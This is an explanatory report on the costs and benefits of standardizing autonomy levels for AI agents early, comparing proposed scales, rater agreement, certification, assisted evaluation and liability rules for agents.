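# The costs and benefits of standardizing autonomy levels for AI agents early

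## What autonomy levels are and why the timing of a standard matters

An autonomy level is a numbered category that describes how far an AI agent acts without a person's involvement. On a typical scale, the person does the work at the lowest level and the software helps on request, while at the highest level the software runs alone and the person can watch it or switch it off. The best-known scale is the one for driving automation from SAE International, an engineers' association, which runs from 0 to 5. Researchers, firms and security groups have proposed many scales for AI agents, but they disagree about what the levels should measure. Some people would make a single scale the shared standard now, while others would leave the categories open until somebody has tested them.

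### Agents, autonomy and capability

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) is a compendium of the many definitions of "agent". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses what several definitions have in common to define an agent as software, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment, such as fetching a web page or clicking a button. The agent's user is the person or other agent that makes the initial request. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without the user's involvement.

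An agent's autonomy level is a design choice. For example, one version of an agent that buys train tickets might show the user the three cheapest trains and wait for a click before it pays. Another version might pay without asking and email the receipt. Both run on the same model, with the same timetable and credit card, and are equally good at finding trains. They differ in autonomy but not in capability, and the developer can turn one into the other with a settings page. So a very capable agent can have a low autonomy level, and a weak one can have a high level if its task is narrow enough.

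Some scales define levels differently. On one scale in *Defining AI Agents*, a level 1 system can carry out a single automated task, a level 2 system can carry out a range of them, and a level 5 system can do everything without oversight. This scale combines what a system can do with how closely anyone supervises it, so a reader who sees only the number cannot separate the two.

### What a number on a scale can carry

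*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names. Stevens's example is football shirts, which still identify the players if any two of them swap numbers. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, the numbers also rank things, so any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well, but swapping two numbers makes the ranking wrong.

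Autonomy levels are meant as ordinal scales, which rank agents from less to more autonomy but don't measure the distance between levels. Level 4 is above level 2, but that doesn't make it twice as autonomous. Stevens warned that averages computed on such a scale are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Suppose one firm runs three agents at levels 1, 3 and 5, and another runs three agents at level 3. Both fleets average 3. Relabeling the five levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 20 keeps their order, and so loses no information, but the first fleet now averages 8 while the second still averages 3. The median, which is the level of the middle agent, is 3 for both fleets before and after, which is why Stevens allowed medians on ordinal scales. An insurer that adds the same surcharge for every level, or a safety team that reports its average level to the board, is assuming that the steps are equal.

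A further problem, which matters more for policy, is that a scale can rank agents correctly by autonomy without reliably indicating how dangerous they are. Feng and colleagues describe a highly autonomous agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but has only a calculator as a tool. They compare it with an agent that has many tools but is less autonomous because it stops to ask its user for feedback. The second agent could very probably do more damage. Anyone who wants to use autonomy levels to measure danger needs evidence that the two rankings mostly agree.

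### Defining, measuring and requiring

A standard is a published document that many parties agree to follow. It can define words, specify how to measure something or set requirements. Standards for noisy machinery, for example, define sound level, specify where to put the microphone and set a limit that a lawnmower must not exceed. A poor limit does more harm than the confusion a poor definition causes among engineers, because it can keep decent lawnmowers off the market or allow ones that damage people's hearing.

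All three jobs are already attached to one scale for agents. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues defined five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They presented their sketches of agents at each level as descriptions rather than prescriptions. They also proposed a measurement, the "assisted evaluation", and a certificate that would cap the level at which an agent may run. In the evaluation, testers run an agent alone on a set of tasks, add help from a user step by step until the agent passes a chosen success threshold, and assign the level based on how much help it needed. In July 2026, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopted the five definitions and tied them to controls that become more rigorous as the level rises.

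People who need a threshold look for existing definitions because writing new ones is slow and invites argument. A legislator uses a level to specify which systems need a permit. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some American state laws use the SAE driving levels. A company's lawyer writes into a contract that the supplier may not run agents above level 3. An insurer asks for the level on a form and bases the premium on the answer. Money and liability now depend on a definition whose text has not changed.

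Vague wording becomes expensive once contracts refer to the levels. At the fourth of Feng and colleagues' levels, the user signs off on "consequential actions", but the paper lists how an agent could reliably identify those actions as an open question. A glossary can reasonably leave that to later research, but in a contract it may determine who pays for a refund that an agent sent to the wrong customer without asking.

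The organizations that write standards cannot make laws. Standards bodies, such as ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), SAE International and Europe's CEN-CENELEC, follow formal procedures for drafting, commenting and voting. Consortia, which are groups of firms or other organizations, write specifications under their own rules, often faster and with less duty to hear outsiders. Documents from either kind of organization gain legal force when lawmakers cite them, which lawyers call incorporation by reference.

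A law can cite one dated edition of the standard or whatever edition is current. With a dated edition, lawmakers know exactly what they are adopting, but if the committee later fixes a bad category, the law keeps the bad one until somebody amends it. If the law cites the current edition, every change the committee makes, including that fix, takes effect in law at once without a legislative vote. Because the scale will probably need repair, this small drafting choice could matter about as much as the wording of the levels.

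### The dilemma of control

The usual statement of the timing problem comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

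Collingridge was writing about technologies, with nuclear power as a leading case, but classifications have the same problem. In its first months, a scale is easy to renumber, but there is no record of how assessors, salespeople and courts will use it. Ten years later that record exists, but by then statutes, contracts, training courses and product labels refer to the scale, and some people's businesses depend on them. The cost of replacing all of that is called the switching cost. Lock-in occurs when this cost keeps a choice in place even though a better one exists.

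*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over some forty years of experience, concludes that the dilemma is less binding than it sounds. Civil aviation became very safe, and the article argues that nuclear power did too, although Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma most strongly. Engineers could build several layers of protection into a fairly small number of facilities, and competent organizations ran them. The article also lists the kinds of risk that have stayed hard to manage, including the risk from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". AI agents are closer to that category than to nuclear power.

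The dilemma also rests on assumptions that a standard-setter can partly change. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies and questions three, about time, knowledge and power. For an autonomy scale, the knowledge assumption is that people learn by waiting, which is true only if somebody runs tests in the meantime. The power assumption is that the scale becomes harder to change over time, and how quickly this happens depends partly on how lawmakers cite it. Collingridge himself looked for ways out of the dilemma. Those that Genus and Stirling list include keeping several options open and favouring decisions that people can later correct.

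### What counts as early

In this report, a standard is early if it comes before people have tested whether raters using its scale agree, whether an agent's level is linked to harm, and whether levels stay stable across product generations. The definition depends on what people know about the scale because age is a bad guide to whether a standard has come too soon.

Agreement means that two assessors who apply the same rules to the same agent assign it the same level. A link to harm means that agents at different levels differ in how often they cause damage or how severe it is; the calculator agent shows why this cannot be assumed. Stability means that a level still describes the same thing when new products replace current ones. By this definition, a standard based on a ten-year-old scale could still be early if nobody had checked whether the scale had these properties.

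Stability is probably the hardest of these for agents, because they change so quickly. One measure of the pace is the Remote Labor Index, a test built on paid freelance work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 projects that human professionals had completed, in fields that include architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents get the same brief and the same input files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. (The evaluators agree with one another more than 94% of the time, so a test of agreement is feasible even for a judgement as loose as that one.)

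In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 it was 41.3%, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, according to Anthropic's model page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%.

Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety also gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work and sent it back for revision. These additions take little away from the point, because the scale would rate agents rather than models, and an agent includes its tools and setup as well as its model. That whole system went from passing one project in 40 to passing two in five within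 about thirteen months.

The assisted evaluation could make an agent's autonomy level rise with its capability, which is what the index measures, even though autonomy is supposed to be separate from capability. Suppose developers build an agent that can consult its user when it is unsure. With this year's model, it fails the test tasks alone but passes once a user approves or rejects its steps, so the testers put it at level 4. With next year's model, it passes alone, so they put it at level 5. The developers haven't changed when the agent may ask or what the user may stop, so its autonomy is the same under the definition but a level higher under the measurement. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure only as a sketch, and it could be fixed, but a standard that adopted both the definition and the sketch today would contain this contradiction.

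### The benefits claimed and the costs feared

People who want a standard soon expect it to give buyers, users and regulators one vocabulary. At present "consultant" is the AI's role at level 2 of one scale in *Defining AI Agents* and the user's role at level 3 of another. Porter and colleagues say levels of autonomy help people compare systems and plan their development. Feng and colleagues expect certified levels to show assessors where to look for trouble and to help developers predict which agents will work well together. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the driving levels as a scale that anchors both regulation and industry practice. One fear about a standard is that it would be too rigid. Porter and colleagues, who would replace the single level with a profile describing a system on eight separate dimensions, object that one number lumps unlike systems together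 and that the wording of levels is too loose for regulators. They point out that carmakers sell "Level 2+" because the official categories leave them uncertain, that a low number can hide real risks, and that industries use the same number differently, since a car at level 3 has a human as a fallback but a ship at level 3 on one maritime scale does not. Underlying these objections is the fear of lock-in, where poor categories stay in force because too many laws and contracts already use them.

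## The scales proposed for AI agents

*Defining AI Agents* compares three scales for agents that each measure something different. Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role left to its user, Morris and colleagues (2023) by the role the AI plays, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) by how much of the work the AI can do alone. Because all three scales have five levels, their numbers look interchangeable on a procurement form.

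| Level | The user's role | The AI's role | The work the AI does alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Tool | A single automated task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Consultant | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Collaborator | Most tasks, with a person making the critical decisions |
| 4 | Approver | Expert | All tasks in certain circumstances |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | All tasks, without oversight |

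Two of the scales use the terms "consultant" and "collaborator", but one applies them to the AI and the other to the user, and the two scales rank them in opposite order. A consultant gives input only when asked. An AI in that role does rather little, so it ranks low on the AI-role scale, while a user in that role leaves most of the work to the agent, so the agent ranks higher on the user-role scale. "Collaborator" describes both parties equally well, yet it is level 3 on the AI-role scale and level 2 on the user-role scale. A contract that allows "nothing above consultant" would therefore permit different products depending on which scale it used.

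### What an assessor would look for

The user-role scale is probably the easiest of the three to apply, because Feng and colleagues list the controls an agent must offer at each level, and an assessor can check many of them by opening the product. At level 1, the user plans and requests or approves every action. At level 2, the user and the agent can hand control back and forth, and both work from a shared record of progress. At level 3, the user can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over. At level 4, the agent asks before consequential actions, and the user can decide in advance what needs approval. At level 5, the user gets an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

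The distinction between levels 3 and 4 is finer than the others. Feng and colleagues follow one request, for a report on generative AI and the American economy, through all five levels. A level 3 agent may ask the user what the report should achieve, while a level 4 agent has already chosen bullet points and asks the user to approve or reject them. They put Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at 2, Gemini Deep Research at 3 and the coding agent Devin at 4, based on public releases and demos in June 2025.

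The AI-role scale describes a relationship, such as "co-equal" collaboration at level 3, which is harder to confirm from a settings page. Morris and colleagues expected higher levels to become possible as AI grew more capable, and they paired levels with risks. People may lose writing skills by relying on a tool at level 1, form one-sided attachments to a digital companion at level 3, and lose their jobs to an AI expert at level 4.

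The task scale, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the SAE driving levels, requires someone to write a list of tasks. The list is fairly obvious for driving but not for office work. A coding agent does most of the tasks in shipping a bug fix and almost none of those in running a software company, so its level depends on which list the assessor has in mind.

### One coding agent on three scales

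Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a bug report in the evening. Overnight, the agent plans a fix, edits the files, runs the tests and repairs whatever fails, without asking the developer for anything. In the morning, it asks the developer to approve the release.

This is clearly level 4 on the user-role scale. It is probably also level 4 on the AI-role scale, where the AI drives the work and the person gives guidance or feedback. There is a weaker case for level 2, where the AI has a substantive role but acts only when called on, because the agent did nothing until the bug report arrived. On the task scale it is level 3, because the agent does most of the work alone but relies on a person for the critical decision.

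Anyone who moves between the scales therefore needs a conversion, and part of one already exists. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents. To be included, an agent had to reach at least level 3, "intermediate", on the task scale, which the Index matched to level 2 on the user-role scale. For the coding agent, that conversion is off by two levels. The error did no harm, because the minimum only had to exclude the least autonomous candidates. But Feng also co-wrote the paper that proposed the user-role scale, and a procurement officer is unlikely to convert between the scales more accurately.

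If the developer switches the approvals off, the agent releases the fix as soon as the tests pass, but the developer can still watch, interrupt, type a correction and let the agent carry on. This agent fits none of the levels on the user-role scale. Level 4 requires the agent to ask before consequential actions, which it no longer does. Level 5 rules out any user involvement beyond the off-switch, but this developer can also interrupt and correct the agent. Level 3 allows pauses and corrections, but a level 3 agent also consults its user as it works, and this one does not.

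The gap matters because this way of working appears to be common. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes a very similar arrangement, in which an engineer hands over a bounded task and stays near enough to interrupt, as the centre of gravity of software engineering. Other scales do have a level for it. The third level of the OECD's four-level scale, also reproduced in *Defining AI Agents*, covers a system that acts on its own unless a human steps in to stop it. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much AI autonomy software developers will accept, uses five levels adapted from older automation research by Endsley and Kiris. At the fourth level, the AI decides and acts while the developer keeps a veto.

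Feng and colleagues could add such a level at any time, but it would belong between levels 4 and 5. The observer level would then become level 6, and every existing document that says "level 5" would refer to the wrong agents.

Feng and colleagues count any person or AI that makes the initial request as the user, so a coding agent can be at level 4, where the user acts as approver, with no person involved. For example, a manager agent, rather than a developer, could hand the coding agent a bug report and approve the release in the morning. The definition makes sense for developers who combine agents, but a regulator who reads "approver" will picture a human being.

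The definition also makes the level depend on who counts as the user, which has little to do with safety. Osmani mentions Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex that passes final approval to a separate reviewer agent. If a developer files a bug report and a reviewer agent approves the release, the developer is the user and the reviewer is part of the system. The user approves nothing, so level 4 no longer fits. The level would therefore change depending on who filed the bug report, even if the same AI performed the same check.

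### Borrowed levels

Specialists in other fields have started to build scales on these patterns. In *A Survey of Data Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed six levels, L0 to L5, for agents that manage, clean and analyse data. They complained that people use "data agent" both for a program that answers one query and for a system that runs a chain of analysis. Users then trust bad results or reject good ones, and when data leaks nobody knows whether the operator or the vendor is responsible. Zhu and colleagues credit the SAE driving levels with clearing up the same confusion over "self-driving", and say they modelled their own levels on the SAE's.

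The lower levels are defined by who is in charge. At L2, a person designs the sequence of steps and the agent carries out some of them. At L3, the agent designs the sequence and the person supervises. At L4, the person stops supervising and becomes an onlooker, so L5 cannot reduce human involvement any further. Zhu and colleagues reserve L5 for agents that invent new data science methods. This measures inventiveness, which an L4 agent could gain without any change in human involvement. The most likely reason for including an L5 is that the driving scale has one.

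*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) adapts the driving scale more carefully. It turns the scale's operational design domain, the conditions under which an automated system is designed to work, into a "clinical operating domain" that also covers the type of patient and whether a dentist can undo the procedure. Drilling into bone carries very different risks from planning the next set of plastic aligners, even at the same level of autonomy. However, the only example at the top of the scale is a hypothetical mobile clinic.

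The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the five user roles as its autonomy levels and lets the person filling in the form choose the level. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. The person also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as data sensitivity and reversibility, and a single 3 makes the whole agent high risk. The framework gives illustrative scores for seven types of agent, and in all seven the twelve scores alone would produce the same result without the autonomy level. A decision-support tool at level 1 or 2 is rated high risk because it may handle regulated data, while a payments agent at level 3 is rated medium.

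One of those twelve dimensions is also called autonomy, and it measures human supervision. It would identify the coding agent whose approvals come from another AI, which the borrowed level misses. The form therefore contains two measures of autonomy that can give different results, and the one with the well-known name is weaker.

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (October 2026), Goujon offered large companies a five-level scale "from automation to autonomy" and a roadmap for migrating to level 4. The roadmap treats a higher level as a goal. Feng and colleagues had argued against reading their own scale that way, saying that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent.

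All this borrowing looks more like habit than convergence. Convergence would be good evidence for a scale if separate groups had studied agents and found the same natural breaks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) lines up five earlier scales by number, and they have little in common besides the numbers. Level 4 is, in turn, a car that provides its own fallback, a medical robot that makes decisions under human oversight, an AI that acts and then informs a person, a program in which the AI chooses among actions a human has made available, and the ability to complete a day-long task.

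Modeling a new scale on the driving levels lets anyone who has heard of those levels see at once which end is which. But the resemblance is no reason to think that five or six is the right number of levels, or that the divisions between them are in the right places.

### Profiles and task-by-task grades

Several numbers can replace the single one. In August 2026 a Google DeepMind team proposed an "agentic profile" in *Nature*. According to 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, the profile has four dimensions:

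- Autonomy runs from A.0 to A.5, on a pattern borrowed from driving automation.
- Efficacy is how much the agent can change its surroundings. It combines the degree of control with the kind of environment, so moderate control over physical objects can rank as high as strong control inside a simulation.
- Goal complexity runs from GC.0, for a system with no goals, to GC.5, for one that can generate its own goals and interpret vague instructions.
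- Generality, from G.0 to G.5, is the range of fields in which the agent can work.

The complexity of an agent's goals and the range of fields it works in often increase together, but they need not. A system that managed the world's air traffic would have very complex goals in a single field, while a simple household assistant would do easy jobs in many fields.

The team drew up profiles of four systems. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, has moderate autonomy but can act only on the board. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general but less autonomous, since it waits for a request and cannot act directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools can browse the web and call other software, which raises its autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. A Waymo driverless car is narrower than Claude, but it has high autonomy and its mistakes happen on real roads. The four systems cannot be sensibly ranked on a single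 scale, and the team attaches different safeguards to different dimensions. For example, it recommends action logs and a kill switch for systems with high autonomy, and regulators who work across sectors for those with high generality.

A profile appeals to anyone worried about lock-in because a committee could redraw the generality levels without changing any rule about autonomy. But it also has more boundaries that could be drawn in the wrong place. Three dimensions with six levels each allow 216 combinations even before efficacy is included, and lawmakers who need a single threshold still have to choose one. 凤凰网 also reports that the proposal remains conceptual, with no working measurements, and that the fineness of its levels still needs validation. Somebody also still has to decide where between A.0 and A.5 to place the coding agent that accepts interruptions but never asks.

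A single label is hard to avoid. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in medical care, recommends reporting autonomy on four dimensions so that one label does not hide important differences. Yet it still gives each robot one label: low, assistant, task-based or high autonomy.

Another remedy keeps one scale but applies it to something smaller than a product. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels for medical software and assigns one to each pairing of a task with an action, in the workflow where a hospital uses it. At A0 the software provides information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares something executable, such as a drug order, which a clinician must authorize for that patient before it goes out. At A3 it acts within set bounds without case-by-case authorization, and at A4 it manages care adaptively. The level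 is based on whether the software has authority to execute the action and whether a human authorizes each case.

This way of grading gives each of the coding agent's actions a grade, even in the troublesome cases. Editing files and running tests are A3 from the start, because nobody authorizes each edit. Releasing the fix is A2 while the developer approves it and becomes A3 when the developer switches approvals off, whether or not anyone can still interrupt. If a second AI gives the approval, the release is also A3, because only authorization by a human counts. However, the buyer no longer gets a single number for the product, but a list of grades that varies from one customer to the next.

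Shujaat also grades by function. In an implant system, software that outlines the jaw on a scan for the dentist to confirm is at level 2, while the robot arm that guides the drill is at level 3. When the dimensions of a grade point to different levels, the assessor takes the highest level of delegated execution. The same rule would reduce a product's list of grades to one cautious grade, but a product with one A3 action would then get the same grade as a product with fifty.

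Evidence from users favours grading autonomy by task rather than by agent. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 448 developers at Microsoft and found that most accepted AI that produces work under their oversight, but the level they accepted varied substantially with the task. It was lowest for design, work with people, and work that developers consider part of their identity. A single level does not suit a developer who wants an agent to write tests freely but leave the system design alone. The study used one ordered scale rather than several dimensions to keep levels comparable across different tasks, so a committee can accept task-by-task grading without accepting profiles.

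These schemes also show some more convincing agreement. Liu and Liu draw their main lines where software begins to prepare executable actions and where it no longer needs approval for each case. Choudhuri and colleagues draw theirs where AI begins to produce the work and where the developer's sign-off becomes optional. The OECD levels change at nearly the same points. The schemes share some ancestry in research on automation, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. But they all distinguish between asking first and not asking, even though they differ in field, numbering and purpose. That distinction looks like a better candidate for early agreement than any complete scale.

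### One person and many agents

A scale can also fail because people start to work differently. Osmani describes a case in software engineering, where the programmer Steve Yegge had popularized a single scale of how far an engineer trusts an AI agent. According to Osmani, the scale was a fairly good proxy for risk in early 2026, but by July it could no longer place people who ran many agents at once, because it combined how far an engineer lets one agent go with how well the engineer coordinates many.

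Osmani separates "agency" from "orchestration". An engineer with one agent that pursues a goal for hours is high on agency and low on orchestration. An engineer with a dozen agents, each making a small change in its own copy of the code, may be low on agency and high on orchestration. At the high end of both scales, a manager agent takes work from a queue, delegates it to other agents, checks their output and brings a person only the decisions that need one. Osmani says some people with this set-up may already run hundreds or thousands of agents.

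This is one practitioner's account, without data, and Yegge's scale rated engineers more than agents, but the same mechanism applies to scales for agents. Suppose 200 coding agents each ask one developer for one approval by morning. Each agent is at level 4 on the user-role scale, just as it would be if it worked alone. At a minute each, the approvals take the developer three hours and twenty minutes, and few people will read the two-hundredth as carefully as the first. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals among the open problems of level 4, but their level describes one agent and its user, so it doesn't reflect how many other agents share that user's attention.

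Osmani argues that the new ways of working don't fit a single scale, but then describes six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Osmani's justification is that orchestration matters only near the top, so one number can represent both axes. That may be true of how a typical engineer progresses, but it leaves out an engineer who runs a dozen closely limited agents. Osmani also says that a good day's engineering involves several levels, which is another reason to grade tasks.

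### Whether raters agree

Nobody appears to have published a study in which independent raters assign levels to the same agents on any of these scales. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of whether classifiers agree, and Shujaat leaves the same test to future work. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* lists subjective scoring as a main limitation and says that users who interpret it differently can get different results.

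Choudhuri and colleagues show how explicit the rules for such a test could be. They sorted 1,535 written survey answers onto their five levels by working down a fixed list of questions, such as whether the answer demanded approval before the AI acts, and stopping at the first match. They could also assign in-between labels, such as L3–L4 for an answer that let the AI act but mentioned neither approval nor a veto. But they were rating fixed text about what developers want. An agent would be harder to rate because it has settings, updates and undocumented behaviour.

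Staufer and colleagues came closer to rating real products. Their index has 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all, and records autonomy level. Seven of them filled in the entries from public information, each taking certain categories of field, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They found discrepancies in 37 fields, under 3%, and settled them by discussion. The low rate is reassuring about the index as a whole, but it covers everything from release dates to emergency stops, and many of these fields leave little room for judgement. Agreement is also easier to reach when reviewing an existing entry than when rating the agent without seeing the first rating.

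A proper test would first have to specify which settings raters should judge. Staufer and colleagues judged the most capable version of each agent that a customer could readily configure, but another rater might reasonably judge the default settings. If an agent had an approval switch, those two raters would assign it different levels even if they agreed on all the facts. The test would also need to correct for agreement by chance. If four in five agents on the market were at level 4, two raters who each assigned level 4 to a random four-fifths of them would agree nearly two-thirds of the time.

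The index already provides documentation for 30 agents, and a handful of raters could place them on all three scales in a few weeks. Until someone does this, a standard built on any of these scales would be premature, if only because there is no evidence on whether raters agree about an agent's level.

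## Certificates and liability rules built on agent levels

Feng and colleagues have already proposed that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run, which would limit what developers can sell. A group of liability researchers proposes that courts use levels to divide responsibility for damage between users and developers. Under either proposal, a one-level mistake would be expensive for a user or developer, so an early standard would probably have to be precise enough to distinguish adjacent levels reliably.

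### How a certificate would work

To get an autonomy certificate, a developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing, and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. Feng and colleagues modelled it on the safety case, where engineers explain what a system must do to be safe, why they believe it does so, and under what conditions their argument holds. The third party could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the testing organization METR, or a company.

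Suppose a firm builds an agent that answers complaints and pays refunds, and claims it is level 4 because it asks a manager before paying out more than $100. The third party would run its own tests, perhaps by sending the agent several hundred made-up complaints and checking whether it paid any large refund without approval. If it didn't, the firm would receive a digital certificate stating level 4 as the agent's maximum. Otherwise, the firm would have to change the agent or rewrite the case and apply again. The certificate would sit in the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

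The harm from assigning an agent the wrong level depends on which rules are tied to that level. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a separate proposal for certifying companies' agents, requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level. Under that rule, an agent that assessors place one level too low would face fewer tests and a lower pass mark than its autonomy calls for.

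### Up to 48 renewals a year

Each certificate covers one technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) in one environment, and a change to either can void it. For example, a new tool that edits a database creates new situations in which the agent might need approval. The developer must then repeat the certification procedure, though Feng and colleagues expect a faster review for minor updates.

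A hypothetical developer that updates its agent every month and sells it for four environments, such as a browser, an email program, a code editor and a phone, could need 12 × 4 = 48 certificate renewals a year. If each renewal took an assessor a week, this product alone would occupy the assessor almost full-time. If 36 of the renewals were minor and took a day each, the total would still be about 19 working weeks.

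Developers also don't control every change to their agents. Staufer and colleagues found that most firms in their index, other than the big AI companies and the Chinese developers, build agents on models that somebody else makes and updates. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among model providers, and 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect outside tools to an agent. A customer who connects a new tool changes the specification, and the certificate may lapse without the developer knowing.

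Automatic checks would handle this better. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants an agent a level for one class of task when its test results meet set thresholds. If repeated tests or production data show a decline, for instance after a model upgrade, the agent loses the level automatically, so nobody has to notice the upgrade and file an application.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) also recommends certifying agents by task, so that permission to compare products doesn't include permission to buy them, and setting stricter requirements for irreversible actions. This fits the evidence that people want agents to have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. But with ten tasks, the hypothetical developer would have to keep up to 480 entries current, which is probably too many to update by hand.

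### What the assisted evaluation measures

Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through assisted evaluation. An agent that passes the first round without help is at level 5. If it fails, a user, who may be a person or another AI, approves or rejects its steps in the next round, as a level 4 user would. In the third round the user also offers advice and preferences, as at level 3, and the user's involvement keeps increasing in later rounds, down to level 1. The user keeps a log, which the testers compare with the descriptions of the levels. Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

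Because the result depends on capability, a good enough agent can reach level 5 even if its developer designed it to consult its user. The refund agent would reach level 5 if it acted on its best guess whenever nobody answered its questions, and usually guessed right. The manager who bought it might still be answering its questions several times a day.

A weak agent produces the opposite error. Suppose another firm's refund agent never consults anyone and often pays the wrong person. It fails the test when it runs alone but passes when a tester rejects its bad payments, so the testers rate it level 4. If customers then run it with nobody approving the payments, the rating wrongly implies that someone is supervising it.

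An agent's level also depends on the success threshold, even if its design stays the same. If an agent succeeds on 80% of each kind of task alone, 92% with approvals and 97% with advice, a threshold of 75% puts it at level 5, 90% at level 4 and 95% at level 3.

Feng and colleagues have a good reply. They say that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent requests, and the standby user helps only when asked. An agent that must wait for approval would stall in the first round and fail, so the test would detect any consultation the developer had made compulsory. It would miss only optional consultation, and an agent that proceeds when its questions go unanswered is arguably more autonomous than those questions suggest. The certificate also states a maximum, so a level 4 certificate for the careless refund agent would mean that nobody should run it without approvals, which is sensible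 advice.

This reply mostly works, but it uses one number for two different things. The autonomy case describes how the agent behaves, while the test result measures how little supervision it needs. A test closer to the definition would keep the user available throughout and record when the agent asks a question and whether it waits for an answer.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) describe how the company's reviewers give each system two ratings. The reviewers first rate what the system can do, from C1 to C5. They then decide what it may do, from A1 to A5, after considering the risk, whether people can reverse its actions and who is accountable. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It is rated C4 because it can plan and carry out the whole job, but the company runs it at A3, with a person approving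 consequential repairs, because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems use. The company could lower it to A2, where it would only recommend repairs, without reassessing its capability. A better model could also raise the C rating without changing the A rating.

Capability and permission aren't fully separate, because the capability rating caps the permission. A C1 system can get no higher than A1, so the harmless calculator agent that runs unattended all day would break the rules. Zheng and colleagues describe only two deployments, both from their own company, and haven't yet studied how consistently reviewers assign the levels.

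### Who pays for the damage

*Levels of Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues, proposed a different five-level scale to help decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. Several of them developed the idea in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a 2025 policy brief from the think tank Interface. Under negligence law, an injured person usually has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. This is hard with agents because one company may have trained the model, another may have built the software around it, and a user may have typed a vague instruction. Perhaps none of them could have foreseen the result.

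The brief uses Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as a model and proposes that responsibility should follow control. At low levels, where the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, the user would be mostly liable. As the agent takes over decisions about when and how to act, responsibility would move to the developer. Strict liability, which applies even if the defendant was careful, might suit level 5 and perhaps some level 4 agents.

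Courts would often hold the companies behind an agent jointly responsible, which would help victims because nobody would have to work out which company's component had failed. Insurers could compensate the victim quickly and then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. Courts would also have a guide to what a careful user could have done. For example, it makes little sense to blame a user for not stopping a payment if the software gave them no way to do so.

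These benefits depend on knowing the level at which responsibility starts to shift from users to developers, and the brief is inconsistent about this. Its summary says the shift starts at level 3, while its main text says users remain liable through level 3. If a level 3 agent sent $50,000 to the wrong account, the developer might owe part of it under the summary but nothing under the main text. This ambiguity does little harm in a discussion paper, but in a statute it would lead to years of litigation.

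### The nominal approver

Interface expects the levels to improve design. If level 5 agents faced a higher standard of care, developers might prefer level 3 or 4 agents with real control points, such as a user's approval for each payment. But a developer could get the same legal benefit from approval requests that users accept without reading.

Suppose an agent's mistaken payments cost $100,000 a year, and the developer is liable for all of it. The developer adds an "approve" button, but busy users catch only a tenth of the losses, so total harm falls to $90,000. If the button shifts all responsibility to the user, the developer saves $100,000 by preventing $10,000 of harm, and has no financial reason to make the approval screen clearer. A court would probably divide liability less crudely, but the incentive exists whenever a lower autonomy level reduces the developer's liability by more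 than it reduces the harm.

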